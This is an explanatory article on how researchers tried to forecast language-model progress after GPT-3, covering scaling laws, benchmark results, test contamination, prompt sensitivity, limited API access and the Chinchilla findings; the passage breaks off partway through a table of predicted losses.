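# Forecasting how fast language models would improve after GPT-3

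## What GPT-3 was and what it left open

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts text, which the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020. It could translate into English, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. It worked in nearly the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had come out fifteen months earlier, and differed mainly in being bigger. If the increase in size had caused these gains, even bigger models might improve further, and from the summer of 2020 people tried to work out by how much and how soon. They fitted curves to training runs, extrapolated test scores, compared models with brains, polled researchers and wrote down numerical predictions that others could later score.

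### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 both have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. These start out random, so the first predictions are random too. During training, the computer hides the next token of some real text, checks how much probability the model gave it, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. It does this for billions of tokens. No one has to label anything, because the text contains the answers.

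*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, offered an explanation of how predicting text could teach a program more than style. Varied text from the web happens to contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, some pages contain a French sentence next to its English translation, and a model that predicts the English words well has learned a little translation.

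Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats per token, and one that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss just under 2. No model can reach zero, because nobody can always know what a writer will put next.

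Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the program uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in total. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was a little over 3 × 10^23 operations.

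Numbers that large are awkward, so researchers often count in PF-days instead. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the model's training at 3,640 PF-days. Of the earlier models in the paper's comparison, Google's T5-11B had used the most compute, at 382 PF-days.

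### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters. Most of its training text came from a 570-gigabyte filtered crawl of the web, to which OpenAI added books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of the GPT-2 collection. Brown and colleagues hardly changed the design. They altered attention, the mechanism by which the network relates each token to earlier ones, so that some layers use only nearby text.

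Calling GPT-3 "the same model, but larger" simplifies slightly, because the training data also grew and became more varied. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, which makes them better than GPT-2 for comparing model sizes. Still, contemporaries mostly credited scale for GPT-3's abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held with others in October 2020. Participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data.

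People were most struck by GPT-3's ability to learn a task from its description. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each task, training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-2 could do some tasks without fine-tuning, but usually badly. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 answered 4% correctly, while GPT-3 answered 14.6% correctly from an instruction alone and 29.9% with examples in its prompt.

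Giving examples in this way is called few-shot prompting. The user puts worked examples into the model's input, and the model's parameters don't change. Suppose someone types the faulty sentence "I eated the purple berries", then the correction "I ate the purple berries", and then a new faulty sentence, "Janet broke Bill on the finger". The most likely continuation is another correction, so a program that only predicts text will write one. Given a somewhat longer prompt of this kind, GPT-3 produced "Janet broke Bill's finger". It also made mistakes, such as leaving out the word "cheap" when correcting a sentence about renting a house cheaply.

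Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens it can read at once. They called the setting one-shot when they gave a single example and zero-shot when they gave only an instruction. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to perform tasks from few or no examples.

It was less clear whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples it was shown or only recognised one it had met in training. Brown and colleagues left this open and suspected that the answer differed by task. The model must have learned translation in training, but it probably had to work out how to use an invented word on the spot. Forecasters have some reason to care about the difference, because if larger models only got better at recognising old tasks, the range of tasks they could do would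 depend on what people had already written down.

### The benchmarks

Most forecasts need something measurable, such as a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Five benchmarks recur in the forecasts made after GPT-3.

- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept only passages where people could guess the word from the whole passage but not from its final sentence.
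- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene or a set of instructions and four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, had a language model write the wrong endings and selected the ones that fooled another model, though people still chose correctly 95.6% of the time.
- ANLI asks whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. For Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid writers composed statements meant to trip up the best models then available, in three rounds of increasing difficulty.
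- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took many of its 15,908 questions from practice material for real examinations.
- MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce the final answer itself, and Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave credit only for a match with the correct one.

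The same percentage means different things on different tests. Random guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 33% on ANLI, but close to 0% on LAMBADA and MATH. "Human level" also depends on which humans take the test. On MMLU, untrained online workers scored 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts, each in their own subject, would score about 90%. On a sample of 20 MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

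### The questions that forecasts ran together

Someone who predicted in 2020 that the next model would draft decent contracts within three years was making at least four predictions, and the evidence for them varied widely in quality.

Part of the forecast was that loss would keep falling as models grew, meaning that they would predict text better. There was good evidence for this. Kaplan and colleagues had found a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size, dataset size or compute, and they saw no sign of the trend breaking at the largest sizes they tried. They added that it must eventually flatten out, since loss cannot reach zero.

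The claim that lower loss will bring useful skills needs a further assumption, because guessing the next token is not the same as doing a downstream task, one that people care about, such as answering a question. In 2019 OpenAI guessed that the two would improve together because such tasks are part of language modelling in general. A year later, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI were more guarded. They pointed out that training counts every token equally, whether or not it matters, and thought that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They expected that other methods would be needed too, including learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on images.

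At the October 2020 workshop, one participant said that the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected it to continue well beyond GPT-3. But the research questions that Tamkin and colleagues drew from the meeting included whether scale would ever lead to causal reasoning or common sense, or whether other techniques would be needed.

GPT-3 also left open which skills larger models would gain, and at what size. Even someone who was sure that larger models would be more useful on average could be quite wrong about how well they would work with contracts. GPT-3 was good at completing stories but did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues suggested a possible cause, that the model processes text only from left to right and cannot easily look back and compare, but they had not tested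 it. There was also no full list of skills to make predictions about. Developers kept finding new ones, such as producing a website from a written description, and the AI Index expected these to be hard to define, let alone measure.

Finally, someone would have to pay for larger models. Training a model with 100 times the parameters of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens would take about 364,000 PF-days, or a year on a machine that sustained 10^18 operations a second. The AI Index observed that even GPT-3 was so expensive to train that only a limited number of organisations could afford such models, and Brown and colleagues added that models of this size are also expensive to run. But workshop participants suggested that a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results, which gave rivals some hope of catching up and the leader a reason to keep improving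 its models.

It is possible to accept one of these predictions and doubt another. Someone could be confident about loss but doubtful about usefulness, as OpenAI's own researchers partly were, or could expect the models to be useful but doubt that any company would pay for them. Funding also depends on the models' skills, because investors will fund a larger model if they see a useful product but not if they see a curiosity. Evidence for one prediction does not automatically support the next, but people sometimes treated the smooth curves for loss as evidence for all of them.

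### Predicting a scale-up and predicting a date

The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues predict the approximate loss of a model trained in a given way from its parameters, training tokens and compute, but not when anyone will train it. To predict a date, a forecaster also has to guess how fast budgets will grow, how fast hardware will get cheaper, and how fast algorithms will improve. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Predictions about scaling leave it out on purpose, because scaling means training with more parameters, data and compute while the method stays largely the same.

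The MATH benchmark shows how much a prediction about model size can differ from a prediction about dates. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated the slow rise of scores with model size and calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. That is more than 10^23 times the size of GPT-3, too large ever to build. The calculation held the methods of 2021 fixed, and the paper concluded that the field would need new algorithms. If a better method reached 40% the following year, anyone who had taken the calculation to mean "never" would be badly wrong, but the calculation itself would remain untested.

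Evidence about dates looked quite different, because researchers knew how long earlier benchmarks had lasted. According to Nie and colleagues, programs took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 to pass it on ImageNet, a set of photographs. Programs reached human performance within a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and took about as long on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE. HellaSwag was created because models had improved so quickly on its predecessor, SWAG. The best models scored under 60% on SWAG when it appeared, and Google's BERT scored over 86% soon afterwards.

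This record reflects all sources of progress, including better methods and bigger budgets, so it is direct evidence of how fast models were improving. But it doesn't show what a tenfold increase in size would do, and researchers tend to build each new test around whatever current models find hard. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had fairly precise evidence about the effect of scale, which didn't indicate when improvements would come, and only rough evidence about the pace of progress from all sources combined.

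### Models that come up later

- May 2020: GPT-3, from OpenAI, with 175 billion parameters.
- December 2021: Gopher, from DeepMind, Google's London-based sister company, with 280 billion.
- March 2022: Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, with 70 billion.
- April 2022: PaLM, from Google, with 540 billion.
- March 2023: GPT-4, from OpenAI, which did not disclose its size.
- From September 2024: the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1.
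- Late 2026: the newest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

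## The measurements available in 2020 and 2021

Outsiders who wanted to predict GPT-3's successors had one main source of data, the results in OpenAI's paper. Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions on dozens of tests, with no examples, one example, and many examples. The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N*, an early attempt to fit curves to the results, counted 63 tests including subtypes, which makes about 1,500 scores. All of these scores came from the same eight models, and OpenAI published only one training run at each size, so a quirk in one run could affect that model's scores on every test.

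The table lists the eight models, with zero-shot scores on two of the tests.

| Parameters | Training compute (PF-days) | Training tokens per parameter | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.6 | 2,400 | 42.7% | 33.7% |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 860 | 54.3% | 43.6% |
| 760 million | 15.8 | 395 | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 27.5 | 230 | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 55.2 | 110 | 67.1% | 62.8% |
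| 6.7 billion | 139 | 45 | 70.3% | 67.4% |
| 13 billion | 268 | 23 | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| 175 billion | 3,640 | 1.7 | 76.2% | 78.9% |

### Equal data and one large gap

Training every model on the same 300 billion tokens isolates the effect of size, but it makes the trend a poor guide to future models, whose developers could choose how much text to use. The smallest model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on fewer than two. After 300 billion tokens, a small model has learned most of what it can, while a large one would still improve a lot with more text. The scores therefore rise more slowly with size than they would have if the data had grown too.

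Anyone who extended these curves was predicting how a bigger model would score if trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Plotting the scores against compute doesn't remove this limitation, because compute is proportional to the number of parameters when the amount of data is fixed. This looked like a minor flaw in 2020 but a more serious one in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on far more data, outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size.

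The uneven spacing of the models' sizes causes a different problem. Among the first seven, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the seventh. On a logarithmic scale, that last step is over a third of the whole range. Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line to the eight scores against the logarithm of model size, and uses it to predict the score of a model 100 times larger than GPT-3. If GPT-3's score had been 5 points lower, the prediction would drop by almost 6 points. The same change in the score of the 2.7-billion-parameter model would move the prediction by less than 1 point.

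OpenAI published no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which makes GPT-3's HellaSwag results hard to interpret. Going from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, nearly a doubling, added 3.5 points. Going from 13 to 175 billion added 8 points, or about 2 per doubling. Perhaps the easy questions were running out, or GPT-3 had too little data for its size, or the 13-billion model was slightly lucky. A model with 40 billion parameters would have helped to separate these explanations. On the third round of ANLI, the smaller models all scored close to chance and GPT-3 reached 40.2%, so the evidence that size helped at all came from a single model. Later developers also released few models in the middle of the size range, and *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), a study of milestone models since the 1950s, called this the "parameter gap".

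Some of the tests were also short. CB, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, has 56 questions in the version that Brown and colleagues used. GPT-3's score of 80.4% on it has a standard error of about 5 points, so a bump in the CB curve is weak evidence of a real change.

The evidence about loss was better. To measure it, OpenAI added six tiny models, with as few as 100,000 parameters, and loss stayed close to the expected curve over two more orders of magnitude of compute than earlier work had covered.

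### Test questions in the training data

Many of the benchmarks came from the web, as did most of GPT-3's training text. If a model's training text includes a test question and its answer, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. This could lead a forecaster to overestimate a model's ability. It could also distort the trend, because larger models memorise more, and scores could rise with size for that reason alone.

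OpenAI tried to keep test material out of GPT-3's training data. It searched the data for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and removed the run along with some of the text around it. If this cut a document into more than ten pieces, OpenAI dropped the whole document. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and OpenAI found it only after training GPT-3, when training the model again would have cost too much.

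Brown and colleagues estimated how much overlap between the test questions and the training data had affected GPT-3's scores. They marked a test question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any document in the training collection. The run was usually 13 words long, but it could be as short as 8 for tests with short questions. Then they calculated GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" questions. If GPT-3 did clearly worse on those, memorisation had probably raised its overall score.

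GPT-3's researchers deliberately used a strict check for overlap between the test questions and the training text. They searched the whole collection of training text, although GPT-3 had trained on less than half of the filtered web crawl, and they counted an overlap even if it didn't include the answer. In three reading tests, the check flagged more than 90% of the questions. In every overlap they inspected by hand, the training text contained the passage but not the questions about it.

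In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the examples were flagged for possible overlap with GPT-3's training data, but in most cases the model scored about the same on the unflagged examples as on the full benchmark. The results for three of the more doubtful tests follow.

| Test | Dirty questions | Score on all | Score on dirty | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3% | 89.9% | 79.3% |
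| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 88.6% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% |

PIQA tests knowledge of how to do everyday physical tasks. GPT-3 did 3 points worse on the clean questions, meaning those with no detected overlap with its training data. Brown and colleagues found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which has much less capacity to memorise. They suspected that question writers had copied some items from web pages and that these items were easier. They couldn't prove it, so they marked the result with an asterisk.

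Winograd consists of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The researchers found 132 of them in the training data, though in a different format, and marked this result with an asterisk too. The dirty share is 45% in their text, but their table implies 60%. Only 109 clean puzzles remained, so the 2.4-point drop amounts to fewer than three puzzles and could easily be chance. LAMBADA had a lot of genuine overlap, but it made almost no difference to the score. For five other benchmarks, four built from Wikipedia and one from children's books, nearly everything was in the training data, and OpenAI left out the results.

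Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean questions may be easier than the dirty ones, which could hide the effect of memorisation. They thought this unlikely because many of the differences were close to zero and the small models showed the same pattern. That is a good argument about the benchmarks as a group but a weaker one about any single test. A search for exact runs of words will also miss reworded questions. Contamination probably didn't create the upward trend in GPT-3's scores, but it could have shifted individual scores by 2 or 3 points, enough to change the apparent bend of a curve through eight data points.

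### Who could use GPT-3

Outsiders could not easily check these results. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and in June 2020 opened an API, through which approved users could send GPT-3 text and receive its continuation. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for research, that few organisations could afford to run a model that large, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the API. In September it still admitted only "a very limited number of researchers" to its academic programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, eighteen months after the paper came out (OpenAI, 2021).

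Two critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, complained in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI had put off their access indefinitely while giving the media wide access. A colleague with access ran their questions for them. Tamkin and colleagues report that participants at the October 2020 workshop also asked who should get access and why.

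OpenAI didn't tell approved users the sizes of the four models it sold, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, ran all four on several benchmarks and compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. Davinci got 74.8% on LAMBADA and 78.1% on HellaSwag, close to the scores of the 175-billion-parameter model. Ada, Babbage and Curie scored close to the models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, respectively. EleutherAI called this evidence of the models' sizes suggestive but not ironclad. OpenAI also kept updating the models, so repeating a test a month later might give a different result.

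Many people without API access tried GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, Latitude's text adventure game. For $10 a month, players could switch from a weaker model, Griffin, to Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. In the comments on *Predictions for GPT-N*, one player who had selected Dragon got gibberish when he asked for Russian and suspected that the game was using Griffin instead. Another had once used Griffin for a whole day without noticing that it had replaced Dragon when a subscription ran out.

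Nick Walton of Latitude (nickwalton00, 2020) explained on Twitter in August that when AI Dungeon players wrote their own opening, GPT-2 produced the first continuation. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. People who tested GPT-3 with a single question of their own were therefore often judging GPT-2. GPT-3 wrote nearly everything after the first continuation, but Latitude had fine-tuned it on adventure stories, blocked some tokens and limited its memory to about the last 1,000 tokens. Walton called the game a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general.

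Walton also said in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) that players could tell very clearly when Latitude switched them to GPT-3. This is compatible with the players' confusion, because the better model may be obvious over many hours of play even though a single strange answer could come from either model.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, describes how they first tried their questions on the game AI Dungeon and dropped those that it answered reasonably. Their colleague then ran 157 tests on GPT-3 itself, of which they judged 71 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They warned that these totals are "essentially meaningless" as a measure of ability, because they had chosen hard questions and kept no record of the ones they dropped. But GPT-3 gave reasonable answers in 45% of the tests,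 although they had selected the questions because AI Dungeon got them wrong, which suggests that the game was a bad substitute for the model. Some of the difference may be luck, since both systems choose their words partly at random.

### How much depended on the prompt

Another difficulty, even for people with full access, was that GPT-3's score depended on the prompt. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% from the passage alone, 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several.

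Nothing in the input indicates that the passage should end after one more word, so a language model also gives probability to longer endings that would be good English. Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as filling in a blank and put completed examples before it. After several examples, GPT-3 reliably supplied one word, but a single example seemed only to make it less reliable. Without the blanks, GPT-3 scored just 77.8%, so the wording contributed more than the examples did.

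The prompt also changed how much scores rose with model size. Adding blanks and examples raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by about 34 points without examples and by more than 60 with them. Two forecasters using the same eight models and the same test could therefore disagree by almost a factor of two about how much size had helped.

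The effect of adding examples to the prompt varied by test. GPT-3's HellaSwag score hardly changed, staying between 78.1% and 79.3%, but its score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with many. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or the style of the answers were unlike most of GPT-3's training data. If so, the lower score is a poor measure of how many of the facts GPT-3 had learned.

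Gwern Branwen, an American essayist who had early access to the API, described GPT-3's benchmark results in *The Scaling Hypothesis* as "sabotaged by bad prompts". He argued that a model's answers can show that it has some knowledge but not that it lacks it, because another prompt might have worked. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a post by another early user, made the same argument. Results on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, soon supported it. Brown and colleagues had found GPT-3 close to the 50% chance level, but other users later got above 70% with a better prompt.

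The settings also affected GPT-3's answers. "Temperature" controls how often the program picks something other than the most probable token, and at zero it never does. In one of Marcus and Davis's stories, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours bleach into some cranberry juice and is about to drink it. At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuation took place in a hospital. At a higher setting, the drinker drank some and thought it tasted OK. Users of the API could also generate several answers and keep the most probable one. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 can give the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero even when this ranking method would nearly always find the right one. Most amateur testers were using AI Dungeon, which didn't seem to offer ranking.

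Taken too far, Branwen's argument would make it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. Successes can also mislead, because a long prompt may give away part of the answer and people who generate twenty outputs tend to publish the best one. Still, a test can provide fairly strong evidence that a model lacks a skill. Branwen tested whether GPT-3 could learn parity, which means telling whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A bad prompt could explain that result, but less naturally than it could explain one wrong answer.

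For a forecaster, the published scores were therefore closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what GPT-3 could do. Scores could also improve without a new model, as people learned to write better prompts.

### When other developers caught up

Models from other developers could have shown which of GPT-3's results were specific to OpenAI, but they took longer to arrive than the six to nine months workshop participants had suggested. About three months after GPT-3's release, Branwen asked whether anyone could name one new dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that predated GPT-3. In spring 2021, Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of about 200 billion parameters, mainly for Chinese and Korean respectively. In August 2021, fifteen months after GPT-3, the Israeli company AI21 Labs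 released Jurassic-1, an English model with 178 billion parameters that outsiders could use through an API.

In December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher and reported results for it and five smaller models on about 150 tasks. This gave forecasters a second detailed set of results across model sizes. But DeepMind repeated both problems with GPT-3's design. It trained all six models on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, and made the largest about 40 times the size of the next largest. It also did not release the models.

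Researchers could not properly examine models like GPT-3 until 2022, too late to inform forecasts from 2020 and 2021. In February 2022, EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, trained with about 30% of GPT-3's compute. In May, Meta published OPT, which it designed to imitate GPT-3. The largest OPT model had 175 billion parameters, and researchers could request a copy. OPT also included models of 30 and 66 billion parameters, which fell in the gap between OpenAI's two largest GPT-3 models.

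Meta also published the OPT team's logbook, which describes the training day by day. Machines kept failing, the loss sometimes shot up, and the engineers restarted from earlier checkpoints and changed settings partway through. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-3's training went more smoothly. Still, the logbook is a good reason to be careful with a curve that depends on one run, since that run's result reflects many improvised decisions as well as the model's size.

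BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, came out in July 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it on a French public supercomputer and let anyone download it. Its training text was in 46 human languages, so its English scores are hard to compare directly with GPT-3's.

Forecasters in late 2026 have results from many model families and can run many of the models themselves. But they often know less about how companies made the leading models than forecasters did in 2020 and 2021. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameters, training tokens and compute, while GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, was its first model with an undisclosed parameter count. Outsiders have had to infer such details from what they can observe. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* guessed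 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, partly because it produced about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens.

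## Training experiments: how far the loss could be predicted

The test scores of eight models were weak evidence, but OpenAI had measured loss on a much larger set of models before GPT-3 came out. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the largest about as big as GPT-2. They trained these on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and measured loss on pages they had held back.

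Little apart from scale seemed to affect the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This helped forecasters, who could not know how a future developer would arrange the layers. The models had trained only on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web text.

### The formulas of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters that has trained on as much text as it can use:

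L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

A second formula gives the loss for a training budget of C PF-days, assuming that the developer divides it between size and data in the best way:

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Both are power laws, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. These curves are straight lines on a graph with logarithmic axes, so anyone can extend them with a ruler. But the constants depend on the text and the vocabulary, so a loss of 2.0 at one company may not mean the same as 2.0 at another.

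The C in Kaplan and colleagues' compute law is an adjusted figure, C_min, which estimates the compute needed to reach the same result with very small batches. Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, and large batches let many machines work at once but waste some of the computation. The adjustment is modest for GPT-3, which trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens. By the paper's formulas, the waste only becomes serious at around 14 million. GPT-3's C_min is roughly 3,000 PF-days instead of 3,640, which raises the predicted loss by about 1%.

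The formulas also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. Training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach, because further improvement would take less compute in a bigger model. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. They had no theory to explain the formulas, and warned that without one it was hard to tell when the formulas could be trusted.

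GPT-3 was a good test of the compute law because its compute was far beyond the range of the fit. The law predicts a loss of 1.76 nats for GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days, and the updated fit by Brown and colleagues, 2.57 × C^−0.048, gives 1.73. The two studies measured loss on somewhat different text, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but the straight line clearly still held when extended a hundredfold.

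Extending the law by another factor of 100 in compute gives a predicted loss of about 1.40 nats per token, or perhaps 1.45 if large batches waste half of the compute. The model would then typically give the right token a probability of about 25%, up from 17% for GPT-3. But the same paper contained a reason to doubt that prediction.

### Where the compute law and the data law cross

Kaplan and colleagues had a third formula, for a large model that trains on D tokens until it stops improving on text it has not seen:

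L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

This works as a limit. If the formula is right, a model trained on D tokens cannot get below L(D), however large it is.

Suppose a developer follows the paper's advice and uses most of each increase in compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model is then trained on less than twice as many tokens. The limit set by the data law falls by only about 6%, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls by 11%, so the predicted loss must eventually drop below the limit. The table shows this calculation, using the paper's estimate that an efficient run needs 20 billion tokens at 1 PF-day and that this number grows as C^0.27.

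| Compute (PF-days) | Tokens used | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 364,000 (100 × GPT-3) | 640 billion | 1.40 | 1.53 |

The two laws do not conflict at small compute budgets, because the model is far from learning all it could from its text. At 10,000 PF-days the two predicted losses are nearly equal. In the last row, the compute law predicts a loss lower than the data law allows.

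Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters and 1.7 nats per token. They called these values highly uncertain, by a factor of ten in either direction, because the two lines have such similar slopes that a slight change in either moves the crossing a long way. The paper contains two slightly different estimates of how the number of tokens grows, and with one of them the crossing is nearer 10^5 PF-days. GPT-3 was trained with 3,640 PF-days of compute, just short of the lower figure.

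The paper concluded that its laws must fail at or before the crossing. It also conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the unpredictability of language itself. Loss would then level off near that value, which GPT-3 had almost reached. The paper suggested that further progress could still be worthwhile, because if most of the remaining loss is noise that no model can predict, a tiny reduction might correspond to a large gain in ability.

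In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images, video, mathematics problems and captioned pictures. In each area, loss followed a power law plus a constant, which is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They also returned to the crossing and explained it differently. Loss had been falling so steeply with compute partly because larger models learn more from each token. But no model can learn more from a token than the data law allows, so the compute curve has to bend and follow the data law as models approach that limit. If they were right, loss would keep falling beyond the crossing as developers added data, but more slowly.

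Someone who read both papers in late 2020 could therefore have predicted three different losses for a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute: 1.40 if the compute law held, about 1.5 if the curve bent to follow the data law, and 1.7 if the remaining loss came from the unpredictability of language itself. The 1.7 prediction had the weakest support. It relied on the point where the compute and data laws cross, which depends on how fast the developer adds text and is therefore poor evidence of how unpredictable language is. If tokens grew as the square root of compute, the limit set by the data law would fall by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, almost as fast as the loss predicted by the compute law, and the two would cross only far beyond any conceivable compute budget.

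### Chinchilla and the shortage of data

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes a scaling law as being, at its core, about dividing compute between model size and data. DeepMind revisited this division in March 2022. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), it trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The largest had ten times as many parameters as any in OpenAI's study.

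"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training data. In one method, the researchers trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, giving smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, the loss was high for the smallest models, which had too few parameters, and for the largest, which had seen too little text. The best size for that budget was the one between them with the lowest loss. In another method, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Both methods showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into about three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

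For the third method, they fitted a formula to all the runs together:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The next term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. For GPT-3, the size term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.25, so GPT-3 was limited more by data than by size. Training it on 1% more text would have lowered its loss by over three times as much as adding 1% more parameters, for the same increase in compute.

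The next table applies the formula to real models and to two imaginary successors of GPT-3, each with 100 times its training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
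| 100 × the size | 17.5 trillion | 300 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
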